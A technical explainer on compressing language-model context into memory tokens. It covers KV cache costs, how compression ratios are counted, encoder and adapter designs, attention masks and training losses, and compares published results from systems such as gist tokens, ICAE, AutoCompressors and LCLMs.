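# Compressing context into memory tokens for language models, and what it does to the quality of the output

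## What memory tokens are and what they save

A memory token is a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, that a language model reads in place of a stretch of text. One model, the encoder, turns a long document or conversation into a small set of these vectors. Another model, the decoder, writes the answer from the vectors without receiving the original text. This saves memory, because a language model keeps a working record for every position it has read, and with long inputs that record can take up more memory than the model itself. If one vector can replace sixteen tokens of text, the record becomes about sixteen times smaller. It is hard to make the vector an adequate replacement for the text.

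### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model looks up each number in a table to get an embedding, the vector that represents that token at the model's input. Memory tokens are possible because the rest of the model works only with vectors, and the input vectors don't have to come from the table.

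The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights. The position of "she" can therefore take in information from a name forty words earlier. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads.

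Later text cannot affect earlier positions, so each position's keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them, and the model stores them in the KV cache. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, and for each new token it reads the entire cache and adds an entry. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic, and the attention part grows with the square of the prompt's length. Decoding takes little arithmetic per step but a lot of memory traffic, because every layer rereads all its cached keys and values each time. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) note in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of memory reduction in language models, that with long contexts and many simultaneous requests, the cache rather than the model's weights dominates both memory use and memory traffic.

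### What the cache costs

Take a decoder with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128, and numbers stored in 2 bytes. Each position in the cache then costs

2 (key and value) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

or 128 KiB. A context of 32,768 tokens fills 4 GiB. Compress that context 16 times and 2,048 memory tokens remain, which fill 256 MiB. A memory token is no cheaper than an ordinary token once the decoder has read it, since it too gets a key and a value in every layer. The saving comes entirely from having fewer positions.

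This model's weights take about 16 GB, and the cache grows larger than that at roughly 122,000 tokens. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Ten users with 32,768 tokens each need 40 GiB of cache in total, or 2.5 GiB after compression.

The memory each token takes up varies a good deal between models. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives a figure of 1.05 MB for LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. That is eight times the figure above, because LLaMA-7B has 32 key-value heads where the example has 8, and the paper counts 4 bytes per number rather than 2.

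Compression saves memory only on the part of the context that is compressed. A question and answer totalling 1,000 ordinary tokens still add 125 MiB, which is little next to the 4 GiB for the uncompressed text but about half of the 256 MiB for the memory tokens. Memory tokens also take up fewer positions than the text they replace, but more space on disk. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, give an example text of 2,572 characters that makes 512 tokens, about five characters each. At that rate, 32,768 tokens of plain text need about 165 kilobytes. If the decoder's embeddings are 4,096 numbers wide, the 2,048 memory tokens that replace the text need 16 MiB, about a hundred times more, so plain text is the better format for archiving documents.

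### Hard compression, eviction and soft compression

Memory tokens are one of three common ways to make a context smaller. The oldest and simplest is hard compression, which keeps the context as text and deletes or rewrites words. Mu and colleagues tested an extreme version for comparison with their own method. They reduced each instruction to its most distinctive keyword, so that "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". A model trained on these keywords did only a little better than a model that got no instruction. Less extreme versions are widely used. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) point out in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex compact long sessions this way. The result stays readable and works with any model, which *AdaMem* (2026), a paper on compressing retrieved passages, describes as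 the main advantage. But the model must still encode the shortened text again for each query, and it loses any exact wording that the summary leaves out.

With eviction, the decoder reads the original text, and a rule then deletes some of the tokens' keys and values from the KV cache. StreamingLLM, as Colaco and Lahjouji describe it, keeps the entries for the first few tokens and for a sliding window of recent ones, and discards the rest. Memory use stays constant regardless of input length, but the model can't answer questions about the middle of the input. Other eviction methods select entries more carefully, often by how much attention each has received. Li and colleagues observe that many of these methods still have to build the full cache before cutting it down, so they save nothing on prefill, and the input must still fit into the decoder's context window.

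Soft compression replaces the text with memory tokens before the decoder reads anything. The name comes from "soft prompts", vectors that occupy input positions but match no entry in the vocabulary. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, argue that such a vector can lie between many token embeddings and so represent something more abstract than any single token. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers has room for 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 entries can convey at most 17.

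The usable capacity of memory tokens can be much smaller than their theoretical capacity. Ge and colleagues compressed 512 tokens of normal text into 128 memory tokens, then had the decoder reproduce the text. The copy scored 99.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. When they compressed 512 random tokens into the same number of memory tokens, the copy scored 0.2. The decoder can predict normal text much better than random tokens, so the memory tokens seem to work more as hints to a model that already knows how prose usually goes than as a container for the text.

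Soft compression also loses two advantages of text, because people can't read the vectors to check what they contain, and the vectors work with only one decoder. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to train a separate encoder for each decoder they tested with *LatentPress*, a system that compresses conversations and documents.

### One passage, from text to answer

Suppose a hospital letter of 1,024 tokens describes a patient's stay, and a doctor asks which drug the patient took home. At a compression ratio of 16, the Latent Context Language Models (LCLMs) of Li and colleagues would process the letter and answer the question as follows.

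The encoder, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, processes the letter in a single pass. It produces one vector per token, and each vector reflects the token and the text before it. The system averages these vectors in consecutive groups of 16, which leaves 64 vectors. Averaging is one of several ways to reduce the number of vectors. An adapter, a small trained layer, then converts each of the 64 vectors from the encoder's format to the format the decoder takes as input.

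The decoder, a model with 4 billion parameters, then receives an opening marker, the 64 memory tokens, a closing marker, and the doctor's question as ordinary tokens. Prefill processes these positions as it would text, computing a key and a value for each one at every layer. As the decoder writes the answer, it can attend to 66 positions for the memory tokens and their markers, instead of 1,024 for the full letter.

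The model never turns the memory back into the text of the letter. The name of the drug, which may have spanned three or four tokens in the original, now exists only as part of one or two averaged vectors, mixed with the text around it. The decoder has to spell out the name from those vectors.

The encoder produced the 64 vectors without the question as input, so the same vectors can serve the doctor's next question too, and a hospital could prepare such vectors for its whole archive in advance. The drawback is that the encoder had to select what to preserve before anyone had said what mattered.

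### What a stated ratio counts

Most papers define the compression ratio the same way. *When Less is More* (2026), a study of how the encoder's size affects compression, divides the number of tokens in the text by the number of memory tokens, and Xu and colleagues divide the number of original tokens by the number of vectors that enter the decoder. The definition is sound, but the ratio can be quite far from how much shorter the decoder's input actually becomes.

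Markers are one cause. Suppose a system wraps each memory token in two boundary tokens of its own. Sixteen text tokens then become three positions, and a nominal 16x shortens the decoder's input only 5.3 times. In the example with 32,768 tokens, the cache would take 768 MiB where the headline ratio promises 256. Li and colleagues avoid most of this loss by putting one pair of markers around a whole span, and when they tally the length of their training data they count the markers as positions. How much the markers cost then depends on how long the span is:

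| Text in one wrapped span | Memory tokens at 16x | Positions with both markers | Actual shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 1 | 3 | 5.3x |
| 32 tokens | 2 | 4 | 8x |
| 288 tokens | 18 | 20 | 14.4x |
| 1,024 tokens | 64 | 66 | 15.5x |

For long documents the markers are negligible. For a chat made of short messages, each wrapped separately, they can halve the benefit.

Text that stays uncompressed has a larger effect on the overall compression. Xu and colleagues pool only the assistant's turns in a conversation and leave the user's turns as they are. When they pool 8 assistant tokens into one vector, the whole conversation shrinks 4.62 times. Pooling 16 gives 6.27, and pooling 32 gives 7.70, so doubling the rate from 16 to 32 adds little. The three figures are consistent with about a tenth of the tokens coming from the user. With a tenth of the text uncompressed, the overall compression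 can't exceed 10x, however heavily the rest is pooled. Xu and colleagues report the overall figure, which is more useful than "32x" because the latter describes only a setting of the encoder.

Very high compression ratios usually reflect how a system divides its input. *FlexComp* (2026), which trains one model to work at many ratios, follows earlier work in cutting contexts into chunks of 510 tokens, so using one memory token per chunk gives a ratio of 510x. That ratio is correct as a count of positions, but it doesn't measure how much of the chunk a decoder can still use.

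The compression ratio doesn't count the work of the encoder, which has to read every original token. This work adds little computation per question if the encoder is small or if many questions share one compressed document. If the encoder is large and the document is queried only once, it can cancel much of the saving.

### Gist tokens, AutoCompressors and ICAE

In 2022, Wingate and colleagues replaced a context with a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors tuned so that the model behaved as though it had the original text. Chevalier and colleagues explain that this required a separate optimization for every new context. Three systems from 2023 made the idea practical by removing that step. Each trains a model once, and the model can then compress a new text just by processing it.

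Mu and colleagues wanted to compress instructions that a service uses repeatedly, such as the standing prompt that tells a chatbot how to behave. They placed one or more special "gist" tokens after the instruction and blocked all later positions from attending to anything before the gist tokens, so that the instruction could influence the answer only through them. The system keeps the keys and values at the gist positions in every layer, so the memory sits in the cache rather than at the decoder's input.

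Mu and colleagues' headline compression ratio of 26x comes from replacing human-written test instructions, which averaged about 26 tokens, with one gist token each. On LLaMA-7B, human judges preferred the gist model's answers to those of an uncompressed control 52.3% of the time, where 50% means parity. On FLAN-T5-XXL, which has a different architecture, the figure was 40.6%. Gisting took 40% less computation than encoding the instruction anew each time, but only 0.11% less computation and 1% less time than caching the full instruction. For prompts this short, the main benefit was storage, since the same space could hold 26 times as many cached prompts.

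Chevalier and colleagues designed AutoCompressors for long documents. An AutoCompressor cuts a document into segments, typically of 2,048 tokens, and turns each one into 50 "summary vectors", or about 40 tokens per vector. The vectors from all earlier segments go in front of the next segment as a soft prompt. The method was meant to extend a model's context window well beyond its original limit and to let a retrieval system prepare summaries of a large collection in advance. The largest version, built on Llama-2-7B, compressed 6,144 tokens into 150 vectors and used them to predict the text that followed. The vectors lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.40 without any earlier context to 5.07. A comparable model reached 4.76 with the full 6,144 tokens and 5.06 with just the last 512 tokens in plain text, so the vectors helped about as much as a plain excerpt one-twelfth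 as long as the context they replaced.

Both of these systems altered the model that reads the memory, but the in-context autoencoder (ICAE) of Ge and colleagues uses an unmodified Llama as its decoder. The encoder is a copy of the decoder with about 1% extra, trainable parameters, and it compresses 512 tokens into 128 memory tokens, a ratio of 4. Ge and colleagues wanted the memory to work for any passage and any request, so they trained the encoder on reproducing texts, continuing them and following instructions about them.

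They also had GPT-4 compare the Llama-2 chat model's outputs from the compressed passage with its outputs from the original. With 256 memory tokens for about 512 tokens of text, the two did about equally well. The compressed version won 22.0% of the comparisons and lost 22.2%, and the rest were ties. With 128 memory tokens it won 19.6% and lost 45.4%, and with 64 it won 13.6% and lost 51.6%.

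## Designing the encoder

Gist tokens, AutoCompressors and ICAE all form their memory by adding special tokens to the text and keeping what the model computes at those positions, but there are now other ways to form it. The designer also has to decide how much text the encoder reads at once, which positions can attend to which, how to convert the encoder's vectors for the decoder, and at what point the decoder takes them in.

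Much of the controlled evidence on these choices comes from an architecture search that Li and colleagues ran before building their LCLMs. Published compressors differ in data, size and training, so one can't tell from their scores which design choice helped. Li and colleagues therefore trained many variants under the same conditions. In every variant, the encoder and the decoder both had the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and started from random weights with the same seed. Each variant compressed text by a factor of 16 and trained on 38 billion tokens with no part frozen. They compared the variants by loss, the error in predicting the uncompressed text around the compressed spans.

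Li and colleagues first compared the designs starting from random weights, because the pretrained encoder they wanted to use later was trained with one kind of attention and one way of summarizing a text, which would have favored those choices. They then retrained the most promising designs at full scale, with a pretrained 0.6B encoder and a 4B decoder, and tested them on real tasks.

### Three ways to form the vectors

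Suppose the encoder reads W tokens, x₁ to x_W, and its last layer outputs a vector h, called a hidden state, for each token. At a compression ratio of N, the encoder has to produce M = W/N vectors.

With appended tokens, the encoder reads M extra tokens, p₁ to p_M, after the text. Its outputs at those positions become the memory:

(h₁, …, h_W, z₁, …, z_M) = Encoder(x₁, …, x_W, p₁, …, p_M)

In *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* (2026), the extra tokens are fixed placeholders with no content of their own, and training adjusts the encoder's weights so that attention brings useful content into those positions. At 16x compression, the extra tokens lengthen the encoder's input by about 6%.

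Mean pooling, the method in the hospital example, needs no extra tokens. It averages consecutive blocks of N hidden states:

z_k = (h_a + … + h_b) / N, where a = (k − 1)N + 1 and b = kN

Concatenation uses the same blocks but joins the states end to end:

z_k = (h_a, …, h_b), a vector N times as wide

The adapter then has to shrink this vector to the width the decoder takes. If each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, the adapter receives 16,384 numbers per memory token at 16x compression, and its first layer is 16 times larger than it would be for a single hidden state.

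For a small example, take four tokens, a ratio of 2, and hidden states of only two numbers: h₁ = (2, 0), h₂ = (4, 2), h₃ = (1, 5) and h₄ = (3, 1). Mean pooling gives

z₁ = ((2 + 4)/2, (0 + 2)/2) = (3, 1)

z₂ = ((1 + 3)/2, (5 + 1)/2) = (2, 3)

Concatenation gives (2, 0, 4, 2) and (1, 5, 3, 1), which still contain all the original numbers. Those numbers can't be recovered from the averages, because z₁ would also be (3, 1) if h₁ and h₂ swapped places or if both states were (3, 1).

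Averaging does less damage than this suggests, because the encoder can learn to store each token's information in different numbers. Suppose it puts what matters about the first token of each pair in the first number, and what matters about the second token in the second. The states (6, 0) and (0, 2) also average to (3, 1), but now the decoder can double each number to recover both. Real hidden states have a thousand or more numbers to divide up in a similar way, although at 16x compression sixteen tokens have to share them. *SeDeM* (2026), which describes a question-answering system that also averages blocks, gives a simpler reason: neighboring hidden states overlap in content, so their mean can serve as a local summary.

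The encoder needs training for compression. In *No Mean Feat*, Feldman and Artzi (2025) built a mean-pooling compressor and found that performance fell by more than 12% when they froze or removed the encoder.

In the from-scratch search, mean pooling matched or beat appended tokens and performed about as well as concatenation. Li and colleagues then compared mean pooling and concatenation at full scale. The table gives four of their seven scores. RULER consists of synthetic tasks, such as finding facts planted in a text, here 4,096 tokens long. LongBench mixes question answering, summarization and code. LongHealth contains multiple-choice questions about clinical documents, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

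| Ratio | Pooling | RULER | LongBench (English) | LongHealth | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Mean | 91.76 | 46.04 | 76.25 | 91.05 |
| 4x | Concatenation | 92.30 | 45.39 | 82.50 | 89.90 |
| 8x | Mean | 85.42 | 42.23 | 71.75 | 87.26 |
| 8x | Concatenation | 87.20 | 42.32 | 79.50 | 87.40 |
| 16x | Mean | 75.06 | 39.08 | 67.50 | 81.05 |
| 16x | Concatenation | 74.50 | 36.24 | 76.30 | 78.90 |

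Concatenation led on five of the seven scores at 4x and on all seven at 8x. Mean pooling led on five at 16x, the ratio Li and colleagues cared about most, so they made it their default. But nearly all of its lead on LongBench's 16 English tasks at that ratio comes from a single passage-retrieval task, where mean pooling scored 81.5 and concatenation 37.0. On the other fifteen tasks, mean pooling averaged 36.3 and concatenation 36.2. Concatenation was almost nine points better on LongHealth even at 16x, so it is probably the better first choice for clinical letters like the one in the earlier example.

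All three methods set the number of vectors by the length of the text. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the encoder instead writes a variable number of discrete codes, so that dense passages can get more of them.

### How much text the encoder sees at once

Encoders usually process long texts in windows, because attention over a whole book would take too much compute. A text of 32,768 tokens splits into 32 windows of 1,024. The encoder can process them in parallel, but the vectors from one window can't reflect anything in another. If a name comes at the end of one window and "she" at the start of the next, the encoder can't connect the two, so the decoder has to.

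At 16x compression, the smallest possible encoder window is 16 tokens, and each memory token then reflects only the text it replaces. Some earlier systems work this way. In the from-scratch search, widening the window from 16 to 256 tokens lowered the loss a lot, and widening it to 1,024 lowered it slightly more. At full scale, going from 16 to 256 tokens raised the score on 4,096-token RULER from 24.85 to 58.37 and the score on GSM8K from 46.55 to 76.80.

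The evidence for the second step is weaker at full scale because the comparison changes two settings at once. The run with a 1,024-token window let every position attend to every other, while the run with a 256-token window let positions attend only to earlier ones. The larger window scored higher on RULER (62.33) but lower on all the other benchmarks, including GSM8K by almost ten points. Most GSM8K problems fit into 256 tokens, so the difference in attention probably caused that drop. Li and colleagues argue that the larger window is the better setting because it scored higher on RULER despite the worse kind of attention. That seems right for RULER, and they found that 1,024 tokens added little time or memory.

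Overlapping windows let the encoder see some neighboring text without producing extra vectors for it. With bidirectional attention and 256 extra tokens on each side, a 1,024-token window grows to 1,536 tokens, so the encoder processes 50% more. The overlap did not consistently improve loss. In one full-scale comparison, it raised the LongBench English score from 33.52 to 36.97 but lowered the RULER score from 71.62 to 62.03.

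### Causal or bidirectional attention

A decoder needs a causal mask, which keeps each position from attending to later ones, because the later text doesn't exist when the decoder generates a token. An encoder reads finished text, so it can use bidirectional attention, in which every position attends to all the others. Results are mixed on whether the extra information helps.

In Li and colleagues' search, causal attention consistently gave lower loss than bidirectional attention. At full scale, with mean pooling at 16x, all seven benchmark scores were also higher with causal attention, including 4,096-token RULER (75.06 against 71.62) and GSM8K (81.05 against 74.53). Within RULER, causal attention was much better at picking one fact out of many similar ones (48.6 against 29.8 on the hardest version), but bidirectional attention was better at collecting several values for the same key (85.6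 against 72.5).

Feldman and Artzi reached the opposite conclusion, that causal attention is a poor starting assumption for compression. They compared three encoders on six reading-comprehension datasets with contexts of under 1,000 tokens:

- Causal tokens, the usual method: appended tokens that attend to the text and to earlier appended tokens.
- Bidirectional tokens: the same, except that the appended tokens can all attend to each other. The text keeps its causal mask.
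- Mean pooling, with bidirectional attention over the whole text.

The table shows their F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, with Qwen3-8B as both encoder and decoder. The same model scored 74.33 with the full text and 23.06 with no context. "Single" means one model per compression ratio, and "multi" means one model for six ratios from 4x to 128x.

| Ratio and training | Causal tokens | Bidirectional tokens | Mean pooling |
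|---|---|---|---|
| 4x single | 67.03 | 69.20 | 71.66 |
| 4x multi | 65.90 | 69.57 | 70.55 |
| 16x single | 56.21 | 60.27 | 63.85 |
| 16x multi | 58.41 | 63.01 | 64.67 |
| 128x single | 47.47 | 46.93 | 47.90 |
| 128x multi | 44.76 | 46.97 | 45.92 |

At 4x and 16x compression, mean pooling scored highest for all six models tested, except Llama3.2-1B at 16x, where bidirectional tokens scored 49.20 and mean pooling 47.28 with one model per ratio. At 128x, the three methods scored similarly. Mean pooling's advantage grew with longer texts. On single-document questions with up to 8,000 tokens of context, a smaller Qwen3 model at 16x compression scored 32.5 with mean pooling and 19.5 with causal tokens.

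Memory tokens with bidirectional attention score up to 11 points higher than those with causal attention. The largest gap is for Qwen3-1.7B at 4x compression, and it may be partly due to a poor training run. The causal version scored 50.90 when trained only for 4x but 57.73 when trained on all six compression ratios, and using the higher score reduces the gap to about five points.

These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the mask changes were different. Li and colleagues changed the mask over the text itself and kept mean pooling. In Feldman and Artzi's main comparison, the two encoders that differ only in their mask differ in whether the appended tokens can attend to each other. Their mean-pooling encoder differs from their causal-token encoder in both the mask and the way it forms vectors, so we can't tell from its higher score which of the two helped.

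The setups also differ in what was trained and on what data. Feldman and Artzi fine-tuned two language models of equal size on reading comprehension and summarization, with small trainable additions to each. Li and colleagues trained all the weights on far more data and a wider range of text. Their full-scale encoder had already learned with causal attention, which could have biased the result in its favor, but causal attention also did better in the runs trained from scratch. The evidence therefore favors causal attention for a mean-pooling encoder trained at that scale. Appended tokens seem to work best when they can attend to each other.

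Recent systems still differ on whether memory tokens should use causal attention. *Compressing Long Context into Answer-Aligned Memory Embeddings for LLM Inference* uses causal attention throughout. *Beyond Compressing Everything* (2026) keeps it for the question and the text but makes attention among the memory tokens bidirectional, on the grounds that they are not text to be generated and so have no natural left-to-right order.

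### One encoder for several ratios

The attention mask also affects whether one encoder can serve several compression ratios. If memory tokens attend causally, the first ones can't depend on how many follow. An encoder that compresses a text into 4 vectors and then into 16 produces the same first 4 both times, so it can't adapt them to the number the decoder will get. With bidirectional attention among the memory tokens, each vector can depend on the total.

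To train for several ratios, Feldman and Artzi compress each example at every ratio, run the decoder on each version, and add up the losses:

Total loss = loss at 4x + loss at 8x + loss at 16x + loss at 32x + loss at 64x + loss at 128x

They then update the weights once. The six versions share much of the encoder's work, so this takes considerably less compute than training six models. With mean pooling, for example, the hidden states are the same at every ratio and only the block size changes.

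At 16x, this training improved bidirectional tokens for all six models, by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Mean pooling lost 1.0 to 2.8 points at 4x and changed little at 16x for most models. Feldman and Artzi suggest that the two methods differ because mean pooling has to use the same hidden states for every ratio, while bidirectional tokens can adapt to the number of tokens available, but they have not tested this directly. The loss is small enough that a single mean-pooling encoder for several ratios is still practical.

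### Assigning each memory token its own block

Mean pooling ties each vector to a particular stretch of text, whereas each appended token can normally draw on the whole window. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how the memory tokens in PCC, an existing compressor, divide up the text. After 1,000 training steps, the tokens' attention was spread across the text. After 90,000 steps, each token attended mostly to one contiguous block, with the blocks in the same order as the tokens. A designer could impose this division from the start instead of leaving the encoder to learn it.

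Liu and colleagues imposed it with a mask. They divide the text into as many blocks as there are memory tokens and apply three rules:

1. A text token attends to itself and to earlier text tokens.
2. A memory token attends to itself and to earlier memory tokens.
3. A memory token attends to the text in its own block and to no other text.

With four text tokens and two memory tokens, the first memory token attends to x₁ and x₂, and the second attends to x₃, x₄ and the first memory token. Because x₃ can attend to x₁ and x₂, the second memory token can also pick up earlier content through the text in its own block after the first layer.

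They tested the mask with a 0.5B encoder and a frozen 8B decoder. At 16x compression, changing only the mask raised the average F1 over four question-answering datasets from 48.80 to 52.01. The new version also passed the old version's best result with about 40% less training time. At 64x compression, it scored 39.72 against 30.59 for PCC, but the PCC figure comes from a different encoder based on the older GPT-2, so the mask may not account for all of the difference.

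It isn't clear how general the block pattern is. Liu and colleagues found no visible order in the 128 memory tokens that ICAE used to compress 512 tokens. Still, the gain from the mask suggests that mean pooling tends to beat ordinary appended tokens partly because the encoder doesn't have to learn which vector should cover which part of the text.

### The encoder's starting weights and the adapter

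Except in experiments, builders rarely start an encoder from random weights. They can start from a language model or from an embedding model, which has learned to represent a whole text as one vector for search. Li and colleagues compared the two at 16x compression, using the end-of-text vector as the memory. The embedding model scored 42.00 on 4,096-token RULER, compared with 38.29 for the language model, and also did better on the other benchmarks except LongHealth, where the two were almost equal. The difference in loss narrowed with longer training, so the choice probably matters most when training is short.

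The adapter has to bridge whatever difference remains between the encoder's vectors and the decoder's embeddings. The one in the LCLMs is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each vector separately:

s = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · RMSNorm(z) + b₁) + b₂

RMSNorm rescales the vector z from the encoder. W₁ and W₂ are trained weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are trained offsets, and GELU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative numbers. The result s has the same width as the decoder's embeddings. A second design adds an attention layer before the MLP so that the memory tokens can exchange information.

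Findings on adapters also conflict. Tang and colleagues, who built a compressor called GMSA in 2025, had found attention-based adapters better. In Li and colleagues' from-scratch search, the plain MLP had lower loss and needed less computation. At full scale the two had similar loss, and Li and colleagues kept the MLP because it needed less computation.

Li and colleagues chose the MLP adapter, but their benchmark scores favor it less than that choice suggests. Only one of their full-scale comparisons changes the adapter alone, and it uses bidirectional attention and overlapping windows. The attention adapter scored 71.91 on 4,096-token RULER and the MLP scored 62.03, while their scores on each of the other benchmarks were within about a point. The MLP scored 71.62 without overlap, so the attention adapter may mostly have compensated for a problem caused by the overlap. They report no such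 comparison for the causal, non-overlapping design they chose.

How much the adapter matters also depends on the models it connects. Feldman and Artzi start the encoder and the decoder from the same language model, so the encoder's vectors already have the right width and roughly the right format for the decoder. Their adapter is a single matrix and contributes only about 0.7%. xRAG, a 2024 system, freezes both the search model and the decoder, so its adapter, a two-layer MLP, has to learn the entire conversion.

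### Input embeddings or keys and values

The memory can enter the decoder as input embeddings, like ordinary tokens, and the decoder then computes the keys and values at every layer with its own weights. The encoder can also supply the keys and values for all layers directly, as with gist tokens. *Cartridges* (2025) points out that the second form is more expressive, because it allows caches that no sequence of input embeddings could produce.

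Storing a memory token as keys and values also takes more space than storing it as an embedding. *CompLLM* (2025) counts D numbers for an embedding of width D, and 2 × L × D for keys and values in L layers, which is 64 times as much with 32 layers. The factor is smaller for decoders with fewer key-value heads. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter decoder, whose embeddings are 4,096 numbers wide, a memory token takes 8 KiB as an embedding and 128 KiB as keys and values, a factor of 16. Both forms take up the same space in the decoder's cache once it has processed the embedding, but the difference matters for a service that stores compressed documents or sends them between machines.

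Supplying keys and values also limits the choice of encoder, because the keys and values have to match the decoder's layers and heads. This is simple if the encoder is a copy of the decoder, but a 0.6B encoder for a 4B decoder would need extra conversion at every layer.

*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) tested how much the richer form helps. Its encoder is a copy of LLaMA-3-8B with about 0.25% extra parameters, and its decoder is the unchanged model. The paper compared it with ICAE, which has a similar design but passes input embeddings. Both compressed up to about 500 tokens into 16, 4 or 1 memory tokens. The table shows the average F1 on five question-answering datasets. With the full text and instructions, the decoder scored 61.36.

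| Memory tokens | Keys and values | Input embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.32 | 44.48 |
| 4 | 42.00 | 41.70 |
| 1 | 38.98 | 25.66 |

Embeddings were practically tied with keys and values at 16 and 4 memory tokens, and at 4 they were better on two of the five datasets. With a single memory token, keys and values were 13 points ahead. Keys and values also reproduced the original text better at every compression ratio, by 12 to 19 points on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence two texts have in common.

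For the same amount of storage, input embeddings score higher than keys and values, though keys and values score higher for the same number of positions in the decoder's cache. In LLaMA-3-8B, the keys and values of one memory token consist of 65,536 numbers, as many as 16 input embeddings. The 16 embeddings scored 44.48, and the single set of keys and values scored 38.98. At ratios of 4x to 16x, where one embedding replaces only a few tokens of text, these question-answering results give little reason to use the larger format.

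## Training the encoder and the decoder

The encoder learns from the decoder's errors, because no dataset contains the correct memory tokens for a text. The decoder predicts text from the memory tokens, and a loss function turns its errors into a single number. The training software then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would alter that number, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

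The encoder and adapter can be trained even when the decoder is frozen. The gradient passes back through the decoder's layers to the memory tokens, and from there into the adapter and the encoder. The choice of loss is therefore separate from the choice of which weights to train.

### Reconstruction, continuation and distillation

For example, the encoder might compress the first four words of "She took warfarin home and bruised easily" into a memory m. Each word counts as one token here, and warfarin is a blood thinner. The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

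Reconstruction makes the decoder reproduce the compressed text. Dai, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Context Compressor for Large Language Models with Embedding-Based Memory*, used this loss to train PCC, the compressor whose attention patterns Liu and colleagues later examined. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

L_rec = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | m, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

At each position, the decoder uses the memory and the correct preceding tokens to predict the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens. Suppose the decoder gives 0.5 to "She", 0.8 to "took", 0.1 to "warfarin" and 0.9 to "home". The four terms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, which average 0.83. The drug name accounts for about 70% of the loss. If the encoder gets the name into the memory and its probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.31. Reconstruction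 rewards exact wording, but it gives "home" the same weight as "warfarin", regardless of whether anyone will ask about either.

Continuation makes the decoder predict the text that follows the compressed passage. If that text is y₁ to y_N, the loss is

L_cont = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | m, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the decoder assigns a probability of 0.4 to "and", 0.05 to "bruised" and 0.6 to "easily". The negative log probabilities are 0.92, 3.00 and 0.51, so the average loss is 1.47. A memory that makes bruising easier to predict will lower this loss, but one that stores only "some blood thinner" would do that about as well as one that stores "warfarin". Training on continuation teaches the encoder to keep whatever helps predict the later text, and does little to make it preserve an exact name unless the name comes up again.

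Distillation compares the decoder's predictions from the memory with the predictions it makes from the full text. Xu and colleagues use the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_KL = (1/N) × Σₜ Σᵥ p_full,t(v) × log(p_full,t(v) / p_comp,t(v))

Here t runs over the positions in the target text and v over all the words in the vocabulary. After "and", suppose the full text leads the decoder to give 0.2 to "bruised", 0.5 to "rested" and 0.3 to all other words together, while the memory leads it to give 0.05, 0.65 and 0.3. Treating the other words as one, the divergence at this position is

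0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.65) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.3) = 0.28 − 0.13 + 0 = 0.15

The continuation loss for "bruised" was 3.00, but 1.61 of that would remain even with the full text, because the text doesn't determine which word follows "and". KL divergence leaves out this unavoidable part and is zero when the memory leads to the same predictions as the text. Forward KL weights each word's term by its full-text probability. The loss therefore rises steeply when the model using the memory gives very little probability to a word that the full text makes plausible. If "bruised" got 0.001 instead of 0.05, its term alone would rise from 0.28 to 1.06.

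### What happens without one of the losses

Li and colleagues first tried training on reconstruction alone. The model learned to reproduce whole sequences with almost no error but couldn't use the memory for anything else. In the runs where they froze the decoder, it could still do other tasks from plain text. They think the vectors had turned into an instruction to copy. When trained on continuation alone, the model could use the memory for other tasks but was unreliable on exact strings.

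Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern during pretraining. Their compressor became much worse at copying when they left out the reconstruction loss, and its continuation loss never settled when they didn't train on continuation. They then fine-tuned each version on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and tested it on four such datasets at 16x compression. The average F1 was 49.78 with both losses, 47.65 without reconstruction and 46.79 without continuation, so fine-tuning made up for most of the effect of leaving out either loss. With no pretraining at all, the score was 23.51, only slightly above the no-context baseline of 19.79.

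The strongest evidence against the value of pretraining comes from *PISCO*, in which Louis, Dejean and Clinchant (2025) present a compressor for retrieved documents. They pretrained compressors on 10 billion tokens with various mixtures of tasks. Some learned to reproduce text almost perfectly, with ROUGE-L above 0.99, but the correlation between copying accuracy and later question-answering accuracy was only 0.20. Pretraining helped when they fine-tuned on few examples but made no difference when they fine-tuned on 450,000 examples.

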